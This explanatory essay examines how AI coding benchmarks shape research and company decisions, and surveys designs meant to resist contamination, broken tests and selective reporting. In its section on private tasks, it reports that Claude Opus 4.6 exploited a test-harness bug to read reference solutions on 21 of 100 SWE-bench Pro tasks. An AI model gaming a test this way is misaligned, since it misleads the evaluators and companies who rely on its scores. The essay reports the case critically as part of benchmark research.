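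A more direct check is to have people do the same work with an older and a newer model. METR did this in its pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. The newer model nearly doubled people's speed, though the task had an unusually clear goal.

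## What do benchmarks do to the choices of researchers and companies?

Benchmarks influence the progress they measure, because people use scores to decide which methods to study, which projects to fund and which models to buy. This influence goes back at least to DARPA's contests in the 1980s, and some of its effects have been very good.

### Contests that changed the field

For about thirty years, DARPA gave large grants to a few leading AI groups and asked for little in return. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) recounts that DARPA's programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers seemed. In 1985 one manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest instead. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before, and the team with the most correct words would win the grant. Every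 team would have to share its methods.

The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system that followed hand-written rules about language. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which uses recorded speech to learn what sounds and words are likely to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. The next year, when five more teams took part, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

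Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, argue that DARPA's contests restored trust, since funders no longer had to rely on researchers' own accounts of their progress. Some researchers complained that the contests were like being back in first grade. But they also began to test their systems every hour on data they had set aside, and some labs joined the contests without DARPA funding.

Quanta Magazine writes that the 1987 result helped cause an "AI winter", a period of low interest and funding. Koch and Peterson date its start earlier and blame the failure of commercial rule-based systems that could not handle unfamiliar cases. They credit benchmarks with helping the field recover.

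ImageNet had a similar effect in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat every other kind of method by more than 10 percentage points. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but graphics cards let its makers train 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Many researchers had looked down on neural networks. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, suggests in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that they might have taken many more years to change their minds without such a striking result on a familiar benchmark.

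A contest can also keep people trying to improve a score after it has stopped mattering. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. A team won in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the winning system. Orr and Kang explain that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. Netflix had also started streaming films in 2007, so it could see what people watched and had less need to predict their ratings.

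### Why academics use the same few tests

Academics usually have to convince reviewers that a new method is an advance, and the easiest way is to set a record score on a well-known benchmark. Koch and Peterson argue that this makes it safest to improve the current best method slightly. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power at least guarantees some improvement, while nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

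Estimates of the number of papers on different machine learning methods between 1993 and 2018 show that research on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013. Research on the main alternatives stayed roughly level and so became a much smaller part of a growing field. Benchmarks only partly explain this shift. Neural networks also benefited far more than the alternatives from graphics cards and large datasets, so researchers had good reasons to switch.

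The choice of metric probably made the switch more complete. Machine learning papers used to commonly plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced these plots.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how heavily researchers relied on a few datasets. They used records from Papers With Code, a website that links papers to the datasets they use, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each of 133 research tasks, such as face recognition. Economists use this coefficient to measure inequality of income. With a correction for small samples, it is

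G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄),

where xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average number of uses. It is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. If a field has four datasets and uses them 28, 4, 4 and 4 times, the coefficient is 0.6.

By 2020, the median coefficient across tasks was also 0.60. Adjusted for the size and age of each task, the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in one part of the study.

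Many fields also relied on datasets made for other tasks. In at least half of the computer vision tasks, these datasets accounted for 71.9% or more of use. Only 7.49% of image generation papers tested their methods on a dataset designed for that task.

The pattern was weaker in language research, where the typical task borrowed far less and concentration increased less or not at all. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy, because researchers can't compare their results if everyone uses a different test. Large datasets are also expensive to build. The data end in 2020, before chatbots changed the field, but academics who work on coding models still have similar reasons to rely on one test. Shibaev and colleagues point to page limits, computing costs and the work of setting up each additional harness.

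A record is also less informative than it looks when the gain is small. *Position* (2026), an essay in favour of judging papers by their ideas, cites evidence that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. A reviewer who insists on a record may therefore reject a paper with a good idea and accept one that set its record by chance.

### What companies and their customers want from a score

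Companies have more freedom to choose their tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Few of these benchmarks were widely used, as 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more as marketing than as standard measurements. Developers may report different benchmarks partly because new tests appear all the time and different products need different ones. But a company preparing a launch also has a reason to leave out the tests on which its model does badly. Academics have less freedom to choose, because they have to explain why if they avoid the standard test.

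For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. Interviewees who worked on products or policy often found public benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, and some built their own tests. The academics were generally more satisfied with public benchmarks as measures of research progress.

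Even sceptical customers can give companies a reason to chase scores, because they may never try a model that scores poorly. Less expert customers may look only at the leaderboard. In his talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which sells training data and makes benchmarks, points out that checking a benchmark's methods takes time and expertise, while anyone can see which leaderboard is popular. He admits that even he can't judge a benchmark without examining it in detail.

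### Who pays for upkeep?

Benchmark authors get most of their credit for publishing something new. Shibaev and colleagues observe that researchers introduce many benchmarks at each conference but widely adopt very few and maintain even fewer. Repairing old tasks and checking for contamination are hard work and bring little recognition, so they often depend on the goodwill of a few people.

Money is another obstacle. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a valid benchmark as something that benefits many people who do not pay for it. In their model, a private producer invests in validity until

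αV′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

Here I is the investment, B is the benchmark's validity, V is the value of that validity to society, and C is the cost. The left side is the producer's gain from investing a little more, and the right side is the added cost. The producer receives only a fraction α of the value, so it stops investing too early.

The shortfall can be large. If the value to society grows with the square root of the money spent, a producer who captures a quarter of that value will spend only a sixteenth of the ideal amount. The model shows why underinvestment would occur under its assumptions, but it does not measure how much there is. Esposito and Zhang also expect benchmark upkeep to become more expensive, because better AI models make easy questions useless and few people can write harder ones.

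Heiner gives a hypothetical budget for a coding benchmark. If 1,000 tasks each take an engineer 60 hours at $250 an hour, the benchmark costs $15 million to build. Replacing a third of the tasks each year costs another $5 million annually. Surge sells this kind of expert work, so it has an interest in high standards, but even a tenth of that annual cost, $500,000, would be hard for most university groups to afford.

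### Training tasks for sale

Developers have much more money for the tasks they train on. Many of these tasks come in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings (such as a codebase or a copy of a website) with a grader that scores the model's attempts.

A training environment for coding can have nearly the same parts as a SWE-bench task: an old version of a project, a bug to fix and a set of tests. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use environments. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Prime Intellect offers bounties for new environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks.

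The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. At the top of that range, $1 million buys 500 tasks, the number in SWE-bench Verified. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and customers paid about four or five times as much for exclusive use.

Estimates of a developer's total spending are rougher. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year and forecasts that this figure will grow three to five times into 2026. The two figures are compatible because the first is a possible budget and the second covers existing contracts.

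The Information reported that one supplier, Fleet, went from $1 million in annualised revenue late one year to more than $60 million the next, and was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $750 million. Annualised revenue is the last quarter's revenue multiplied by four, so Fleet had earned about $15 million in that quarter.

This trade makes it easy to give in to the temptation Sutskever described, which is to choose training tasks with the launch-day evaluations in mind. A developer can buy thousands of tasks in a benchmark's format without copying any test questions, so searching the training data for those questions would not reveal the practice.

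But developers are also paying for skills that the best-known benchmarks hardly test. Barber and Denain's interviewees saw strong growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Some coding environments now include the issue trackers and editors that programmers use. One supplier said mathematics tasks were easy to make but transferred less well to other abilities, and another person thought demand for them might be shrinking. Developers who cared only about scores would have little reason to worry about transfer.

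### When a company relies on scores for safety

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangers such as the ability to help someone carry out a serious attack. OpenAI uses capability measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling such risks. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough to release, and can affect research priorities.

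Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. One model can solve 60%, but the grader is broken on some tasks and rejects a fifth of the model's correct solutions. The model scores 48%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. Another model, tested with a working grader, can solve only 40% by itself but finds published answers to another 15%. It scores 55%, so the company adds safeguards that the model may not need.

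The consequences are reversed for a test of safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with an attack. An inflated score could lead a company to release a dangerous model, and a deflated score could lead it to hold back a safe one. A company that knows only that a benchmark is inaccurate therefore can't tell which way to be cautious.

Graders can hide very large differences in ability. Heiner describes a task from AutomationBench in which an agent has to enter a phone number. The grader accepts only one format for the number, which the instructions don't specify. Anthropic's small Haiku model and its much stronger Fable model both score 20% on this task, although Heiner says that Fable gets it right 80% of the time.

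Research priorities can go wrong when a benchmark score is too low or too high. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2% on the original SWE-bench Pro but solved almost every task on the repaired version. The original score might have led Anthropic to work on the fifth of the tasks that the model seemed unable to do. An inflated score would hide a real weakness, and researchers might move on before fixing it.

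OpenAI does not give an example of a safety decision that went wrong because of a faulty benchmark. It also reports results on a variety of tests with each release, which should limit the damage from a fault in any one of them. The danger is greatest when a single score determines whether a model crosses a threshold, or when several tests have the same fault.

### Does the field correct itself?

There is a good case that these problems are temporary. Researchers introduced SWE-bench after HumanEval proved too narrow, and they introduced LiveCodeBench to deal with contamination. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro in July. Dan and colleagues then published a repaired version of Pro.

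Shibaev and colleagues consider this argument and are less optimistic. They note that in 2024 researchers were already raising concerns about leaked answers and weak tests in SWE-bench. OpenAI removed many faulty tasks that August when it created SWE-bench Verified, but many others remained, and OpenAI kept reporting scores for another year and a half. In August 2026, Shibaev and colleagues still described SWE-bench as the most popular benchmark for testing language models on software engineering.

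Correction seems to be getting faster. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than a year after the benchmark came out. The company says faults are now easier to find because AI models can inspect the instructions, tests and failed attempts in much greater depth than was practical before.

But models are also improving quickly. The leading scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro had both reached about 80% by the time OpenAI gave up on each benchmark, leaving only about 20 points for further gains. Heiner's innocent explanation for abandoning a benchmark this late is that a developer may not know which tasks are broken until its models have solved the others. In the meantime, the broken tasks affect which models and training methods look best.

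Companies also sometimes keep reporting scores on old tests long after better ones appear. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists eleven major model releases between April 2025 and March 2026, seven of which included an MMLU score. By then MMLU was about five years old, and Google had claimed in 2023 that its Gemini model had passed the human score. It is reasonable to use an old test to compare new models with old ones, but it does little to show which new model is better.

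Even a prompt correction may come too late for some decisions. A company that chose a coding model in the spring of 2026 because of its SWE-bench Pro score may have signed a year-long contract or built software around that model. It would then have to decide whether OpenAI's findings in July justified paying for a new comparison.

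## Which benchmark designs hold up better?

Repairing a benchmark does little to help a company that has already chosen a model because of a faulty score, so benchmark makers have tried designs meant to be less prone to faults. Most of these designs deal well with one fault, but some make another worse.

### Private tasks

If a task has never been public, a model is unlikely to have seen the answer in training. SWE-bench Pro's 276 start-up tasks have never been public, and Scale AI publishes scores on them separately from scores on the 731 public tasks.

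In the runs that Deng and colleagues compare on the benchmark's website, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the start-up tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. GPT-5's higher public score of 41.8% comes from a different run, so it is not directly comparable with the start-up score.

Newer results are more informative. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, copied Scale's two leaderboards in September 2026. Four models had run both sets of tasks in the same harness, mini-swe-agent.

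| Model | Public tasks | Start-up tasks | Points lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

GPT-5.4 lost 10.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 on the start-up code. That code may simply be harder, but this would probably have lowered all four models' scores by similar amounts. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so luck could explain much of it, especially since these two models' losses differ the most of the four. If the difference is real, GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from knowing the public projects, or it may be worse at the kind of code that start-ups write.

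Scale could run a better comparison with its held-out tasks, which come from open-source projects similar to the public ones. A large gap between those two sets would be much clearer evidence of contamination, but Scale does not plan to put the held-out results on its leaderboards.

Testing a closed model also means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. ARC Prize therefore keeps two hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It uses a "semi-private" set to test commercial models over the internet and saves a fully private set for contest entries that run without internet access.

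The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes. Scale turned project histories into tasks in much the same way for all three sets. OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks broken, so a similar share may be broken in the private sets.

Private code is also expensive to obtain, which tends to keep these benchmarks small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from code that the company licensed from other businesses, with tasks such as calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, has a success rate of 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so the standard error could be as high as 15 percentage points, even with repeated attempts.

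Secrecy also does not prevent shortcuts inside the test environment. Morph describes a March 2026 bug report about mini-swe-agent, a test harness that had let models search a project's full change history, including the reference solution. The user who reported the bug found that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited it on 21 of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The harness's developers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not said whether the scores in the table came from the fixed version.

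### Dated tasks

Another way to avoid contamination is to use only problems that are newer than a model's training data. LiveCodeBench records the date each programming problem was published, so testers can choose a suitable period for each model. On LiveCodeBench, one of DeepSeek's coding models did considerably worse on problems published after August 2023, around when its training data ends.

A drop like this could also mean that the newer problems were harder. To check, testers can use a second model with a later cut-off. Suppose model A's training data end in March and model B's in September. Both score 70% on tasks from before March. On tasks from April to August, A scores 50% and B scores 65%. B could have seen both sets, so its 5-point drop is a rough estimate of the added difficulty. The other 15 points of A's drop are probably due to contamination in the older tasks.

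*Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that models do far worse on SWE-bench-Live, a newer collection of GitHub tasks, than on the original SWE-bench. It suggests contamination as a possible reason. SWE-bench-Live also draws on a wider range of projects, which could explain some of the gap, so this is weaker evidence of contamination than a drop within one benchmark on tasks dated after a model's training cut-off.

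Dated benchmarks need a constant supply of new tasks. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) write in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* that the most laborious step in creating them is getting each old version of a project to run. SWE-bench-Live uses an AI agent for this, which reads the project's documentation, tries the installation commands and debugs them. SWE-rebench also collects and checks tasks automatically.

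This makes it practical to add tasks regularly, but each batch may be small. With 50 new tasks in a month, a score of 50% has a standard error of 7 points, and next month's score will be on different tasks. A model with internet access can also look up the answers to recent tasks. In a SWE-bench-style task, the project must already have accepted a fix before anyone can build the tests, so the solution is usually online by the time the task is released.

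### Tests that get harder

In a dynamic benchmark, testers look for questions that the current best model gets wrong and add them to the collection. Developers then train a better model on the enlarged collection, testers look for its mistakes, and the cycle repeats. This should avoid saturation because the test gets harder as models improve.

Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has proved that progress under this procedure can stall after a few rounds. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model fails on one rare kind of question, which makes up 1% of real use. Testers add many such questions, and the next model learns to answer them but fails on a different 1%. If there are enough rare kinds of question, this can continue for a very long time, with users still seeing a failure 1% of the time.

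Building a benchmark from the tasks a model fails can raise the share of broken tasks. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate tasks are broken, so that no honest attempt can pass them, and the model solves 80% of the other 90. It fails the 10 broken tasks and 18 sound ones. A benchmark made from those 28 tasks would be about 36% broken, compared with 10% for the original pool.

This method is also unfair to the model that testers used to find the questions. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the first will score 0% on a test made from its own failures, and the second will score 80%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the difference would be smaller, but testers should still leave the first model out of the ranking.

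### Tasks written for their tests

Many of the bad tests in SWE-bench came from reusing tests that programmers had written for another purpose. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) measured how much this matters, using a program that looks for names, file paths and exact messages that a test requires but the instructions never mention.

On SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger programming tasks, 25 of the 98 graded milestones had a test that depended on an unstated name or path a model could not have inferred. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. To check that the names were responsible, Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution in each of 128 cases, and the tests no longer compiled in 126 of them.

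Ding then examined four other benchmarks. At least a third of the tasks had this fault where the instructions were release notes or AI-written summaries, but almost none had it where people had screened the tasks or written them for their tests. This is a good reason to use purpose-written tasks and to be wary of automatic pipelines that have an AI model write the instructions. The effect on rankings can be small, though. Removing the affected tests from SWE-Milestone changed scores within individual projects but left the overall ranking much the same.

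Writing everything from scratch does not prevent other mistakes, as the unclear prompts in DeepSWE showed. *Auditing DeepSWE* also discusses a reference solution that fails its own test.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, avoids hidden names in a different way. It gives the agent the user documentation and a finished program that it can run but not read, and the agent has to write new code that behaves the same way. The agent can name its functions as it likes, and if the instructions leave something out, it can find the answer by running the original. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite.

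An AI agent wrote ProgramBench's tests, and the benchmark's creators kept only those that the original program passed and a dummy program failed. *ProgramBench Vetted*, from the company Vetto, presents 50 new tasks with extra checks for duplicate tests, unfair requirements and ways to cheat. Since the programs are open source, models may have seen their code in training. Vetto argues that this does not mean a model can reconstruct the code from the program's behaviour. That is plausible, but hard to be sure of for a program as famous as SQLite.

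### Human judgement

Even a fair test suite can pass code that a project would reject, as METR found when maintainers reviewed AI-written patches. Human reviewers can notice faults that nobody thought to write a test for. In OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. This works for documents and designs that no program could grade, but evaluating each new model takes more expert time.

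Rubrics make expert judgement easier to reuse. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses them in its FrontierCode benchmark. Maintainers of open-source projects write a list of criteria for each task. The score is a weighted total, but a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero. For example, if preserving users' saved settings is a blocking criterion, a patch that loses them gets zero even if its code is tidy.

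Cognition has already had to revise the benchmark. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes stricter criteria for correctness and design, more emphasis on thoroughness, and larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines than in version 1.1. The six models that Cognition compares scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the old version and between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one, which separates them much better.

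Five of the six models stayed in the same relative order. The sixth, Cognition's own SWE-2, fell from third on version 1.1 (50.0%) to last on version 2.0 (23.9%), which makes it hard to argue that Cognition designed the new version to favour its own model. SWE-2 may have fitted the old benchmark too closely or may struggle with larger tasks. Because Cognition changed the tasks and the standards together, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

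Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for AI development, tries to combine realistic requests with automated grading. Its *Senior SWE-Bench* describes a SWE-bench Pro task that asks for Google Books to be added as a source of book data. The instructions are 6,008 characters long and mention about 39 names from the code. Listing these names is fairer to the model, but few programmers would write such a request to a colleague. Snorkel's version of a realistic request has 639 characters and no names from the code.

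Because the request is so short, the grader has to accept many different solutions. Snorkel uses an AI "validation agent" that follows instructions from experts, reading the submitted code and writing tests to fit it. A model could therefore give its function any name and still pass. However, two models may face different tests, and the validation agent can make mistakes.

Snorkel also reports how many solutions are "tasteful". A tasteful solution must pass the tests, stay under a limit on bloat, and meet minimum scores on a rubric, on following the project's usual practices, and on taste relative to an expert's solution. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 leads on the basic measure with 56.8%, but only 15.9% of its attempts are tasteful. Claude Fable 5 scores 46.5% on the basic measure and 29.1% on the tasteful one, so which model comes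 first depends on the choice of grader.

This may reflect a real difference in code quality. METR's maintainers also found GPT-5's code worse than that of Anthropic's models. But the tasteful score depends on several cut-offs that Snorkel chose, and an attempt that narrowly misses one of them gets no credit. A company that cares more about working code than style could reasonably prefer GPT-5.5.

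In *Bad benchmarks and evals*, the software engineer Dan Luu lists Senior SWE-Bench and DeepSWE as bad benchmarks, and complains that people cite them to "prove" that their favourite model is best. Both were recent attempts to fix the problems of SWE-bench. A new design may remove a well-known fault, but people have had less time to find its other faults.

### Batteries of varied tasks

The designs discussed so far each try to improve a single benchmark. Shibaev and colleagues instead recommend testing models on a range of coding tasks, such as completing and editing code, locating bugs, answering questions and navigating a project. In their experiments, only the additional tests showed how little of the models' gains on SWE-bench Verified carried over to other work.

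One proposal is for developers to report the result of each test separately instead of combining them into one score. Suppose a developer trains a model for one of five tests and gains 20 points on that test alone. The average rises by 4 points, which looks like modest general progress. Separate results would show that the model improved a lot on one test and not at all on the other four.

Shibaev and colleagues think that choosing the tests for a battery requires an agreed list of coding skills, programming languages and kinds of project, and they offer only a rough sketch of one. A battery is also expensive to run and maintain, and upkeep already gets little money or credit. If the battery became the new standard, developers could train for every part of it. And if all the tests use the same kind of grader, they will miss the same faults.

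Shibaev and colleagues therefore suggest different methods for different purposes. A single benchmark is enough for quick checks during development, and a set of benchmarks suits research on small models or new training methods. A company adapting a model to its own code should have its programmers try the model on real tasks. For the most advanced models, they favour open-ended trials, such as hackathons in which organisers assign AI assistants to teams at random and judge both the results and the users' experience. They warn that human judges are expensive, have inconsistent standards and may reward style over substance.

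### No leaderboard without an audit trail

None of these designs tells the reader of a launch announcement what has already gone wrong with a benchmark. Ganhotra proposes a rule for this, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", in an essay that *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication. The audit trail would accompany the score and explain:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
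- which names and other details the tests require without saying so
- what the benchmark's owners did to limit leaks of the answers
- how much uncertainty remains
- what the model scored on any cleaner subset, alongside the full score.

The last item can change a comparison. Suppose auditors judge 418 of 500 tasks sound and 82 flawed. Model A solves 410 sound tasks and 40 flawed ones, and model B solves 390 and 60. Both score 90% overall, but on the sound tasks A leads by 98% to 93%. Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study that compared models' performance on test problems that resembled their training data with performance on those that did not. On HumanEval and MBPP, the gap was between 32% and 62.5%. The familiar problems may also be easier, but a single score does not show the gap.

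Companies already disclose some of this in footnotes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted beside its SWE-bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. But it also reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to such private tests. Their owners could publish an audit summary without revealing the tasks.

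According to Morph, a developer who had submitted a high score on SWE-bench Pro, 570 out of 731 (78%), asked Scale not to publish it. No rule requires developers to do this. The developer explained that seven patches had come after failed attempts at the same tasks, and that 371 entries contained traces matching later versions of the projects or public tests, which readers could not have learned from the score alone.

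An audit trail makes faults visible but does not repair them, and it depends on the honesty and effort of whoever writes it. Publishing every hidden requirement would also help developers train for the test. An audit trail works best together with other designs. For example, a private benchmark could use new tasks written for it, and its owner could publish an audit and have people grade a sample of the solutions. The table shows how much each design helps on its own.

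| Design | Contamination | Bad tests | Shortcuts | Narrow training | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Strong protection | None, and outsiders can't check | Some, as answers are not online | Little | Some, if the owner publishes all results |
| Dated tasks | Strong while the tasks are new | None | Little | Little | None |
| Tests that get harder | Some, from new questions | Can make the problem worse | None | Some | None |
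| Purpose-written tasks | Strong until the tasks leak | Some | Little | Little | None |
| Human or rubric grading | None | Some, by catching bad work that passes | Some, if graders see how the model worked | Little | None |
| Varied batteries | Little | Little | Little | Strong until developers train for the whole battery | Some, if developers must report every part |
| Audit trail | Reveals some of it | Reveals many of them | Reveals some of them | None | Some |
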